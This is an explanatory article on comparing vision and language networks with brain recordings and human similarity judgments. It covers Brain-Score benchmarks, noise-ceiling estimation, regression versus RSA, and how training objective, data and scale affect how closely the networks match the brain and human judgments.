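| Benchmark | Recordings or responses | Stimuli |
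|---|---|---|
| V1 | 102 macaque neurons | 315 texture images |
| V2 | 103 macaque neurons | 315 texture images |
| V4 | 88 macaque recording sites | 2,560 object images |
| IT | 168 macaque recording sites | 2,560 object images |
| Behaviour | Choices between two object names | 240 object images |

The V4 and IT recordings come from two macaques, each implanted with one electrode array in V4 and two in IT. The monkeys passively viewed greyscale pictures of 64 objects from eight categories, such as faces, chairs and boats. The objects were computer models, pasted onto natural backgrounds at random positions, sizes and angles to make recognition difficult. Each picture appeared about fifty times, for 100 milliseconds each time. The benchmark uses the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a regression on 90% of the images,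 tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times.

The areas are therefore tested on different images. The textures suit V1 and V2 but contain no objects, and the object pictures contain no colour. A difference between a network's V2 and V4 scores could come from the images as easily as from the areas.

The behavioural benchmark measures how closely a network's pattern of errors matches people's. On Mechanical Turk, 1,472 people saw each picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects it showed, such as a dog or a bear. There were ten pictures of each of 24 objects, and each picture's object was paired with all 23 others. To get comparable answers from a network, the researchers train a simple classifier on the network's representations of 2,160 other pictures. If the classifier gives a new picture a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "bear", the network's score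 on that choice is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

Schrimpf and colleagues converted the network's and people's answers to d′, a measure of discrimination that corrects for a tendency to favour one answer. They then subtracted the average for each pair of objects. Otherwise a network could score well just because dogs are harder to tell from bears than from zebras, without capturing which dog pictures people find hard. The score is the correlation between the network's remaining values and people's, corrected for noise. People make mistakes, so a network with perfect accuracy cannot get a perfect score.

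MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page describes a platform with dozens of datasets that now covers language as well as vision. Networks rank differently depending on the dataset. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* compared 80 vision models on 69 of the platform's measures and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. Brain-Score's overall ranking uses a plain average, which gives more influence to measures on which models differ more. Behaviour accounted for 95% of the variance in the overall score and neural predictivity for 33%, so a high rank at that time was mostly evidence of human-like behaviour.

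### Choosing a layer for each area

A network may have dozens of layers, and the one that best predicts V1 is unlikely to be the one that best predicts IT. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) require that each brain area be assigned a layer before a model is scored. They want a model to be a hypothesis that experiments can contradict, which would be harder if the layers could change for every dataset. Whoever submits a model specifies which layer best predicts each area, according to BERG's *brainscore_vision*, the guide to a tool that simulates recordings with Brain-Score models.

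Researchers usually find that layer by trying several on real data. Trying 20 layers and reporting the best inflates the score a little, because one of them may score highest by luck. Gokce and Schrimpf used the same public recordings to choose layers and to score models, so they checked their results against recordings that Brain-Score keeps private. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated, so the choice of layer had hardly distorted the comparison between models. They also chose the layers once for each architecture, using the version trained on the full dataset, and kept them for versions trained on fewer pictures.

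### Other recordings of vision and language

Brain-Score's monkey recordings are precise, but they cover few sites in the brain and use artificial pictures. The Natural Scenes Dataset uses photographs of everyday scenes and covers the whole cortex, though only at the coarse resolution of fMRI. Eight people each saw about 10,000 photographs in the scanner and had to say whether they had seen each one before. The scanner had a 7-tesla magnet, more than twice as strong as that of the usual research scanner.

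Several datasets use the photographs from THINGS, so researchers can compare a network with both brain activity and odd-one-out choices for the same kinds of object. In THINGS-MEG, four people saw 22,500 of these photographs while sensors recorded their brain activity over time. In a companion fMRI dataset, three participants each saw the same 100 of the images in all 12 sessions, so researchers can estimate a noise ceiling. A newer dataset contains spiking activity from macaque V1, V4 and IT in response to more than 25,000 THINGS photographs. That is about ten times as many images as in Brain-Score's V4 and IT benchmarks, and the THINGS photographs show real objects in colour.

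To study language, researchers give a language model the same words as the participants and use its representations as X. These studies often reuse three older datasets. Francisco Pereira and others (2018) scanned people with fMRI as they read several hundred sentences, arranged in short passages. Idan Blank and others (2014) also used fMRI, scanning people as they listened to stories. Evelina Fedorenko and others (2016) used ECoG to record from a few patients with epilepsy as they read eight-word sentences one word at a time. Unlike fMRI, ECoG is fast enough to separate the responses to neighbouring words. Neighbouring moments in a story resemble each other, so predictions can look too accurate when the test data come from moments between those used for training.

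### How accurate are the ceilings?

People often hear a story only once, so there may be no repetitions to average. Researchers then estimate the ceiling by comparing participants with one another. One method correlates each person's response with the average response of all the others. Most language studies instead fit a regression that predicts one person's recordings from those of the others. They repeat this with more and more people and extrapolate to an infinite number.

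Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived formulas for what the common methods of estimating noise ceilings measure. They describe the recording from a site as a weighted mixture of underlying signals, plus noise. The methods work well if the weights are the same on every repetition, as they nearly are when one person sees the same pictures again under the same conditions. But all the methods tend to give ceilings that are too low when the recordings come from different people, because their brains mix the signals differently.

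For the correlation with the other participants' average, the estimate approaches

true ceiling × cos(w, w̄)

as the number of people grows, where w is one person's weights and w̄ the average weights. More participants don't remove the error. Suppose that the true ceiling is 0.50 and the cosine is 0.8, so that the estimate is 0.40. A model with a raw correlation of 0.30 then gets a corrected score of 0.75 when it should get 0.60.

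The regression method can in principle avoid this error, because it can reweight the other people's signals. But it uses every site in every other participant as a predictor, and recordings are rarely long enough to fit so many weights. In simulations where the true ceiling was known, the method's estimate levelled off far below it. The usual extrapolation adds to the underestimate by assuming that the estimate levels off quickly. Maier and colleagues suggest that this underestimate may be why published models often score above their supposed ceiling.

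When researchers average over participants and use the split-half method, the error shrinks as the number of people grows. If the variance of the weights between people is about equal to the square of the average weights, then by the formulas the estimate is 13% too low with five people and 3% too low with sixteen. Dividing a model's score by this estimate would make the result about 15% too high with five people and 4% too high with sixteen.

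Other errors make the noise ceiling too high. If repetitions share noise, such as from slow scanner drift, the methods count it as signal. The ceiling can also be too high at sites with weak signals in short recordings. Estimates of the signal variance there are sometimes negative by chance, and the methods set these to zero but keep the estimates that are too high, which raises the average.

Maier and colleagues also applied the methods to THINGS recordings and to fMRI data from 16 people who watched an episode of the television series *Sherlock*. The estimates changed with the number of repetitions or participants much as the formulas predict. This match doesn't reveal the true ceilings, because many different values would produce the same curves. Maier and colleagues therefore give no single figure for how wrong published scores are, and recommend reporting an interval from the raw score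 to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. In the example above, the interval would run from 0.30 to 0.75.

An interval this wide weakens claims that a model has explained nearly everything there is to explain. It also weakens comparisons between brain areas or datasets with different ceilings. Comparisons between two networks on the same recordings are less affected, because both networks' scores are divided by the same ceilings.

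Researchers also have to choose what the ceiling should represent. Repeated recordings from one person show how much of that person's response a model could predict, including anything peculiar to that brain. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues for also measuring how similar brains are to one another, and notes that this similarity is typically below the within-person ceiling. So a network could fall well short of the within-person ceiling and still predict a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain does.

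### Why regression and RSA can disagree

An encoding model gives every unit an adjustable weight, while standard RSA has no parameters to fit and counts every unit as it is. Consider one recording site that responds to animals and a network with two units. The first unit also responds to animals, and the second responds strongly to snow in the photograph:

| | Dog | Wolf in snow | Car | Truck in snow |
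|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording site | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow unit | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A regression can predict the site perfectly by giving the animal unit a weight of 1 and the snow unit a weight of 0. In RSA, however, the rank correlation between the site's distances and the network's is exactly 0 over all six pairs of pictures. For example, the dog is at a distance of 0 from the wolf and 1 from the car at the recording site, but 5 from the wolf and 1 from the car in the network.

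A network can also do well on RSA but worse on regression. Suppose most of the activity in an area separates animals from vehicles, and a few sites respond to size. A network that separates animals from vehicles but has no information about size could do well on RSA, because size contributes little to the overall distances. A regression would fail to predict the sites that respond to size, and those sites count as much as any others when the scores are averaged.

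Regression doesn't detect features that the network represents but the recorded brain sites don't, while RSA can miss properties that contribute little to overall similarity. Neither method shows whether single units behave like single neurons, because rotating a layer's space mixes all its units together without changing the distances between pictures or how well ridge regression predicts brain responses.

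The case for regression is that the brain may use information in much the same way. Raugel and colleagues define a representation as "linearly readable information", meaning anything that a weighted sum can extract. On this view the snow unit does no harm, since a later stage could ignore it. RSA is more suitable for finding out which things the network itself treats as alike. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* tests an intermediate method on human IT. This method reweights the principal components of each layer, and then the layers, before comparing the tables. As with the linear probe for human judgments, some of the match is then due to the fitting rather than the network.

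### Do early layers match early areas?

A good score in every brain area doesn't show that a network processes pictures in the same order as the brain, so Raugel and colleagues computed two more scores.

The spatial score uses fMRI. For each brain region, Raugel and colleagues fitted encoding models to 22 layers of DINOv3 and found the layer that best predicted the region's activity. They then correlated that layer's depth in the network with the region's distance from V1 in millimetres. The correlation was 0.38. Regions near V1 tended to be best predicted by early layers, and distant regions such as the prefrontal cortex by late layers. Raugel and colleagues call distance a coarse measure of a region's place in the hierarchy, since the order of processing doesn't strictly follow it. This may partly explain why the correlation is modest.

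The temporal score uses MEG. It is the correlation between each layer's depth and the middle of the period in which the layer's predictions reached at least 95% of their own maximum. The correlation was 0.96 (a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.84). Early layers best predicted the first responses to a picture, and late layers best predicted later ones. Both scores depend only on where or when each layer does best, so a network could have a high temporal score even if its predictions were weak throughout. The 95% threshold doesn't correct for noise either, because it is relative to the layer's own best result, not a noise ceiling.

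The order also depends on the network and the test. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2023) matched each fMRI voxel with the network layer that best predicted it, and found that different training methods led to very different hierarchies. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) used a stricter test, replacing a layer's activity with activity derived from brain recordings and checking whether the rest of the network could still recognise the object. On three datasets, every ventral stream region, including the early ones, corresponded best to the later layers. An early layer may predict V1 well because the two share much of their variation, even if the network doesn't need that variation to recognise the object.

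## Which training choices bring a vision network closer to human similarity judgments?

The standard test of a vision network is its accuracy on ImageNet, where it has to pick the right label for a photograph out of 1,000. This accuracy was almost unrelated to agreement with human similarity judgments when Muttenthaler and colleagues scored nearly 80 existing networks on the THINGS triplets in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022). The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy was 0.099, which means that one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other.

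The triplet format does not explain why more accurate networks are no better at matching people's odd-one-out choices. The researchers also built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups, such as fish or flowers. Two pictures in each triplet came from one group and the third from another, so the labels fixed the right answer. Accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy, so more accurate networks are better at finding the odd one out when labels define it.

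The networks differed in size, design, training data and training task, so a correlation across all of them can hide the effects of individual factors. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also compared smaller groups of networks that had more in common.

### Objective, architecture and size

The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve, such as the probability of the correct label. The table shows ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, after training on ImageNet photographs with nine different objectives:

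| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot | Probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Labels, ordinary softmax | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| Labels, softmax with a penalty on large class scores | 77.7% | 47.7% | 54.2% |
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| MoCo-v2 (contrastive) | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| Barlow Twins (non-contrastive) | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
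| SwAV (non-contrastive) | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| RotNet (rotation) | 54.9% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Jigsaw (puzzle) | 48.6% | 39.6% | 50.1% |

The three networks that learned from labels were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their zero-shot scores differed by up to five points. The network with the highest zero-shot score used cosine softmax, which scores each class by the angle between the photograph's vector and a vector for the class. Label smoothing is a popular adjustment that moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to all the others equally. Compared with ordinary softmax, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.9% to 77.6% but lowered the zero-shot score from 50.9% to 45.8%.

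The other six networks learned without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 use contrastive training, which gives two altered copies of one photograph similar vectors and different photographs dissimilar ones. Barlow Twins and SwAV also give the copies similar vectors, but they use other methods to keep the network from giving every photograph the same vector. RotNet is trained to predict the angle of a rotated photograph, and Jigsaw is trained to put shuffled pieces of a photograph back in order.

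The contrastive networks beat Barlow Twins and SwAV by about five points, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that pushing different photographs apart helps. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only a handful of networks, which different teams trained with different settings. After probing, the contrastive networks did as well as the one trained on labels with ordinary softmax. Photographs without labels apparently provide much of the information that people use, even if the network does not arrange the objects as people would.

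Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Sixteen networks of various designs, all trained on ImageNet with ordinary softmax and the same settings, ranged from 71.7% to 80.8% in ImageNet accuracy, but their probed scores all lay between 55.0% and 56.1%.

Size did not help either. The sixteen included ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, which scored within about 0.1 points of one another. Another 152-layer ResNet, from a different source, was more accurate on ImageNet (82.3% against 79.3%) but less human-like, with a much lower probed score (50.7% against 56.0%).

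### Training data

Larger and more varied training data brought the clearest gains. Some of the evidence comes from comparing vision transformers trained on ImageNet with otherwise similar ones trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version with about 21,000 classes. With the larger dataset, the probed score rose from 48.3% to 56.6% for a small transformer and from 50.5% to 56.5% for a medium-sized one, but stayed at about 51% for a large one.

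The best probed scores, about 60% to 61.5%, came from CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC, which learned to match pictures with their captions, and from a very large vision transformer. The transformer learned to classify JFT-3B, a private Google collection of about three billion photographs in some 30,000 classes. It did as well as the others without learning from captions, so captions are probably not essential. But all these networks differ from the ImageNet ones in size and objective as well as data, so the comparison does not show exactly how much the data contributed.

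Even these networks fell short of the noise ceiling, which is 67%. VICE, the model fitted to the human choices themselves, gets about 64% right. It had the advantage of learning from judgments about the same objects, but its score shows that more of the choices can be predicted. The caption-trained networks learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion pictures but scored about the same as one another, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap. They suggested that networks might need other kinds of supervision. One such kind is fitting a network to human choices, and a model of this type in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) reached 61.7%.

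Networks trained on EcoSet agreed with human similarity judgments less than networks trained on ImageNet. Johannes Mehrer and others published EcoSet, a collection of photographs, in 2021. They based its categories on what people talk about most, partly to bring networks closer to human perception. AlexNet's probed score was 51.3% with EcoSet and 53.8% with ImageNet. ResNet-50 scored 50.6% with EcoSet and between 53.7% and 56.1% with ImageNet labels and ordinary softmax, depending on the training settings. Muttenthaler and colleagues had only three EcoSet networks to test, so these results don't settle how the two datasets compare.

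The training objective and training data also affected how closely networks matched human judgments on two datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen, while architecture and size again did not.

### What networks and people weigh differently

How well a network matches human similarity judgments can vary widely between concepts, which an overall score doesn't show. When Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by VICE dimension, networks trained on ImageNet had the worst zero-shot scores on one animal dimension, while caption-trained networks did well. On vehicles, the caption-trained networks were among the worst, and ResNets trained with cosine softmax were the best.

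Probing made the ranking more consistent across concepts. The caption-trained networks and the JFT transformer then did best on almost every concept, with an especially clear lead on sports-related objects. Most networks represent the properties that matter most to people. A regression on their representations explained more than 70% of the variance in the leading VICE dimensions, but it did worse on the less important ones.

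Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind such scores by treating a network as a participant. They used the representations of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, to compute the odd one out in 20 million triplets of THINGS photographs. They then applied VICE to these choices and to the 4.7 million human choices, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

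Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, labeled each one as mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. VGG-16 and four other networks had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions, although this visual bias was smaller in CLIP.

Even dimensions that seem to match can differ in content. The overall similarity tables of VGG-16 and people correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. But one of the network's animal dimensions had very low values for some photographs of animals and high values for cages, mesh and natural objects that are not animals, while the matching human dimension was limited to animals. Similarly, the network's "string" dimension, unlike the human one, included other thin, curved objects.

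Mahner and colleagues tested which dimensions were behind each choice in 10 million triplets by removing one dimension at a time and recording how much the probability of the choice changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for the human choices, while visual and mixed ones mattered more for the network's. In a sizable share of triplets, the network and people made the same choice because of different properties. These cases count as full agreement in odd-one-out accuracy.

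The raters worked in the same laboratory, which could have affected their ratings, but an analysis using a language model's text representations showed a similar visual bias. The instructions may matter more, since people told to judge only by appearance would presumably have produced more visual dimensions.

### Training on a handful of classes

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, a preprint first posted in May 2026, Mehta and Bonner trained networks on as few as two classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, and a network that has to distinguish a beagle from a basset hound needs features that most people would ignore when comparing a dog with a canoe.

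They made the labels in three steps:

1. They passed about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through a trained network, usually CLIP or AlexNet, and recorded the resulting vectors.
2. They found the principal components of these vectors.
3. They split the photographs at the median of each component. One component gives two classes, two give four, and n give 2ⁿ.

With CLIP, the first component separates natural things from manufactured ones. The second, less intuitively, separates big cats from fruit on branches.

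Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random weights to predict 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of these classes. For comparison, they trained a network with the same architecture, photographs and settings on the usual 1,000 labels. The new networks never received CLIP's vectors. With eight classes, each photograph's label carries at most three bits of information, one for each split.

Mehta and Bonner scored the networks using RSA with the 66 SPoSE dimensions of the THINGS judgments. They chose the best layer using 370 objects and tested it on the other 1,484. The scores are correlations, so they are not comparable with odd-one-out percentages.

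An AlexNet-style network trained on eight coarse classes derived from CLIP matched human similarity judgments better than the same kind of network trained on 1,000 classes. It also did better than every ready-made network tested, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. It outperformed the 1,000-class network on 82% of the objects. Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the data, still did better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full dataset. ResNet-50 and two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, also matched human judgments better when trained with coarse labels.

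Several control experiments narrow down the explanation:

- Labels made from raw pixel values, which mostly reflect colour and brightness, produced poor agreement. In higher visual areas of the brain, these networks did worse than an untrained one.
- Labels from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, beat the 1,000 labels on human judgments from ten classes upwards.
- Eight hand-made classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also beat the 1,000 labels on human judgments. They did not do quite as well as the eight classes from CLIP.
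- Keeping only the leading principal components of the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the result, so coarse training does more than discard detail.

The labels therefore have to be meaningful, and their meaning came indirectly from people, who wrote the captions used to train CLIP and compiled WordNet. The hand-made distinctions are ones neuroscientists already knew to be important in visual cortex. Training on EcoSet, which also has fewer and broader classes than ImageNet, did not help. But EcoSet changed the photographs as well as the labels, while Mehta and Bonner changed only the labels.

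A network can score well on RSA just by separating broad categories, which coarse training encourages. The scores for single objects don't solve this problem, because they compare each object with all the others, most of which belong to different categories. Testing only on animals would show whether the network also captures which animals people find similar.

The comparison with CLIP and DINOv3 is also zero-shot, and CLIP improves greatly with probing. Mehta and Bonner did not test their lead over these ready-made networks for statistical significance.

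The brain results were less striking. Mehta and Bonner compared their networks with spiking activity from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques and with human ventral stream data from the Natural Scenes Dataset. In both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to the brain data as the 1,000-class network, as measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA).

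In encoding models of the human data, networks trained on coarse categories performed nearly as well as the 1,000-class network with eight classes and matched it by 32. The regression in an encoding model can give broad categories extra weight when the network does not, so coarse training may mainly change how strongly the network represents those categories rather than what information it contains. Training had little effect on the match with early visual areas, and an untrained network matched macaque V1 best.

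Together with the 2022 results, this strengthens the case that the training objective matters more than the architecture. It also makes it less likely that a network needs an enormous dataset to organise objects as people do, at least into broad categories.

### Models that answer in words

Researchers can ask a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, the odd-one-out question much as they would ask a person. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices among the 1,854 THINGS objects from language models and multimodal models. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, identify the two main models as the text-only ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

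Du and colleagues derived 66 interpretable dimensions from the choices. Some were semantic, such as "animal-related", and others perceptual, such as "fine-grained pattern". SPoSE also finds 66 dimensions in the human data, but the content of the dimensions is better evidence than their number. Du and colleagues' dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that respond selectively to bodies, places and faces. The multimodal models agreed with human choices more consistently than the text-only ones, according to Xinhua (2025).

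Much of the structure in human similarity judgments seems to be available from text alone. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), the internal representations of LLaMA3-70B, a language model, predicted human choices on THINGS triplets, even though the participants had judged photographs. The predictions stayed below the noise ceiling, and the model diverged from people on some visually grounded dimensions.

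*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* contains scores from October 2026 for several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test used human choices that the fine-tuned models had not trained on, with a noise ceiling of 68.7%:

| Model | Immediate answer | Answer after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% |
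| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | not reported | 56.6% |
| Gemma3, 12 billion | not reported | 55.8% |

Without reasoning, the three versions of Qwen3-VL were not far above chance, and the largest did worst. With reasoning, the largest was the best of the three, but the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL still scored higher. The last two rows use a sixth of the test triplets. Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, reached only 52.0%. Fine-tuning on explanations derived from the human dimensions brought the other models to between 56% and 59%.

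Telling the smallest Qwen3-VL which dimension to reason about lowered its agreement with human choices from 53.4% to 49.0%. For each triplet, the researchers gave it whichever of the 66 dimensions had most influenced the human choice. A model can apparently have access to the right property and still apply it differently from people.

None of these scores is much higher than the 53.9% that the JFT transformer reached in 2022 without any fitting to human data. The comparison is rough, because the newer models answered in words, while the researchers computed the transformer's choices from its representations. The newer models are also fairly small, so the strongest current systems might do better. Still, over several years, agreement with humans on triplets has not improved as much as performance on other tasks.

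### A benchmark that compares pairs

In *Aligned Machine* (November 2026), Li, Groos and Bent used a different task, in which volunteers saw two pairs of items and chose the pair whose members were more alike. The items were words, photographs or a mixture of the two. The 115 volunteers made 25 choices each, covering 872 different comparisons. A model guessing at random would be right half the time.

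The benchmark includes five multimodal models, all versions of CLIP or SigLIP released between 2021 and 2023. Overall, they agreed with people on 52% to 57% of comparisons. They did best on pairs of photographs (58.5% to 63.5%), worse on mixed pairs (51.5% to 56.1%) and worst on words, where some fell below 50%. Seven text-only models, which could handle only the word comparisons, agreed with people on 57% to 69% of them.

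These numbers are little evidence of how human-like the models are, because people hardly agreed with one another. Li and colleagues paired words at random from a list and matched each word with a photograph, so many comparisons must have been between two pairs of unrelated things. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The benchmark has no noise ceiling to correct for this.

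There were also only 100 comparisons between pairs of photographs, so each model's score has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst multimodal models. The mixed comparisons averaged only 1.4 judges each, so the lower scores on them may partly reflect noisier human answers.

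## Which training choices make a vision network predict visual cortex better?

Networks that are good at recognising objects also tend to predict activity in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), even if they were not trained on brain data. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, showed this with thousands of small networks that differed in settings such as the number of layers. They tested the networks on 5,760 pictures of objects, which they had also shown to monkeys while recording from 168 sites in IT. Among networks with random settings, the correlation between recognition accuracy and how well a network predicted IT activity was 0.55. It was 0.78 among networks whose settings were optimised for accuracy, and the most accurate of these predicted IT activity as well as networks whose settings were optimised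 to predict it.

Yamins and colleagues then built a more accurate network with four layers, which accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical model given only the category of every picture predicted IT significantly less well, so the network's success was not just because both it and IT separate categories.

Neural networks have become much better at recognizing objects since 2014, but not at predicting activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) reports that they explain about half the variance in IT, roughly the same as for the past ten years, and that the networks most accurate at object recognition predict IT worse than less accurate ones. Researchers have therefore looked for other training choices that might improve prediction.

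### Size, data and architecture

Because ready-made networks usually differ in several ways at once, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They varied the architecture, the size and the number of training photographs, which ranged from one per category to the whole of ImageNet or EcoSet. An 18-layer ResNet alone came in 33 modified versions, some with a sixteenth of the usual width and others with four times as much. Gokce and Schrimpf scored all the networks on Brain-Score benchmarks and fitted a curve to each kind of score:

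neural predictivity = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

error-pattern agreement = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

C is the amount of training computation, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. The first number in each formula is the score that networks approach as C grows, and the rest is how far they fall short of it. At C = 10⁶, the shortfall in neural predictivity is 0.55 × 0.11 = 0.06, which gives a score of about 0.42. A hundred times as much computation (C = 10⁸) halves the shortfall and raises the score to 0.45. Unlimited computation would add only another 0.03. Between C = 10⁶ and C = 10⁸, error-pattern agreement rises from about 0.39 to 0.54.

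The formula for error patterns has no such plateau below 1, but it also rises slowly. It reaches 0.9 only when C is about 10¹⁹, a hundred billion times 10⁸. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes and datasets they tested. But the plateau in neural predictivity does not seem to be limited to their own networks, because it also appeared across 94 ready-made ones they tested, including CLIP and DINOv2, which had learned from much larger collections of pictures.

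The plateau of 0.48 and the 48.5% from 2014 are similar only by coincidence. The plateau is a correlation-based average over V1, V2, V4 and IT, whereas the 2014 figure is the share of variance explained in IT.

More training pictures raised the scores more than extra parameters did. To compare the two, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a formula for the misalignment L, which is 1 minus the average of the four neural scores and the behavioural one:

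L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures the network sees during training. The second term is the shortfall from having too few parameters, and the third is the shortfall from seeing too few pictures. Computation grows roughly with N times D, so a fixed budget can pay for a larger network or for more pictures. According to the fit, the best choice is to increase D in proportion to C^0.7 and N in proportion to C^0.3. With a hundred times the computation, this means showing about 25 times as many pictures to a network four times as large. These exponents imply that α is more than twice β, so the shortfall from too few parameters shrinks faster.

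The scores were predicted to level off at similar values: 0.44 when enlarging networks that had the full training data, 0.46 when adding ImageNet pictures, and 0.48 when adding EcoSet pictures. Networks trained on EcoSet had matched human odd-one-out choices less well than those trained on ImageNet, so a dataset that improves one kind of match with humans may not improve another.

Architecture mattered mostly when data were scarce. In a convolutional network such as a ResNet, each unit responds to a small region of the picture, and the network applies the same filter everywhere. This resembles the organisation of early visual areas, and such networks predicted brain activity fairly well even before training. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and must learn how to combine them. They started with lower scores and needed more data to improve, as did ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional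 design. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the brain, did especially well when trained on few pictures. With enough training, all of these architectures reached similar scores.

The good start of convolutional networks did not extend to behaviour, where every network's error-pattern agreement was close to zero before training. Training improved predictions of later brain areas more than early ones. The gain was smallest for V1, increased through V2 and V4 to IT, and was larger still for error patterns.

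### How brain-like representations develop during training

Raugel and colleagues varied size, length of training and type of picture separately, using eight versions of DINOv3 that they trained from scratch. They compared the networks with human fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset and with MEG recordings of people looking at THINGS photographs. For four versions that had trained on the same 1.7 billion pictures, the average correlations with the fMRI data were:

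| Version | Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The largest of these networks has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but its score is only 11% higher, and each increase in size added less than the one before. The scores are raw correlations, averaged over many voxels that the networks predict poorly. The gain was larger in higher regions such as the prefrontal cortex than in V1 and V2.

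It is unclear whether the trend continues beyond this range. The largest DINOv3, with 7 billion parameters, trained for twice as many steps, but its reported average is 0.09, below even the small version's. Raugel and colleagues left it out of their size comparison, so its average may not be comparable with the others.

They tracked this largest version during training. Its average correlation with the fMRI data was 0.03 before training and reached half its final value after about 2% of the training steps. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, reports that this took 200,000 steps, or about 800 million pictures.

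The network's predictions for V1 and V2 reached half their final accuracy early in training, and those for prefrontal regions much later. The time a region took to reach this point had a correlation of 0.91 with its distance from V1. In the MEG results, the network likewise came to match the brain's early responses to a picture before the late ones.

The regions that the network matched last also expand most between infancy and adulthood (expansion has a correlation of 0.88 with half time). They have a thicker cortex, slower activity and less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training may partly mirror the development of the human cortex. But these four properties tend to change together from sensory areas to higher ones, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence, and the recordings came only from adults. A simpler explanation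 is that complex features take longer to learn, in networks and perhaps in children too.

DINOv3's spatial score of about 0.4 depends on ordering the brain areas by their distance from V1. The published version also used a standard map that places each region on a scale from sensory areas to areas that combine several senses. On that measure, the score rose from −0.32 to only 0.13.

### The content of the training pictures

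Raugel and colleagues also compared three other versions of DINOv3 that had the same architecture and number of training pictures (10 million) and differed only in what the pictures showed. One network learned from everyday photographs, mostly from the web, another from satellite images and the third from microscope images of cells. All three became better at predicting brain activity during training, but the one with everyday photographs did best on the encoding, spatial and temporal scores. It did better even in V1, where one might expect edges and textures from any source to be enough.

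Raugel and colleagues think this may be because human brains have experience with everyday scenes and not with satellite or cell images. But the brain experiments also used everyday photographs, so only the network trained on such photographs was tested on familiar material. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record brain activity while people look at satellite or cell images, ideally including people who work with such images.

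The variety of a network's "visual diet", meaning the pictures it learns from, also seems to matter. Colin Conwell and others (2024) compared many ready-made networks and found that very different architectures could predict the brain about equally well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that the most consistent factor in the 2024 comparison was the variety of the visual diet.

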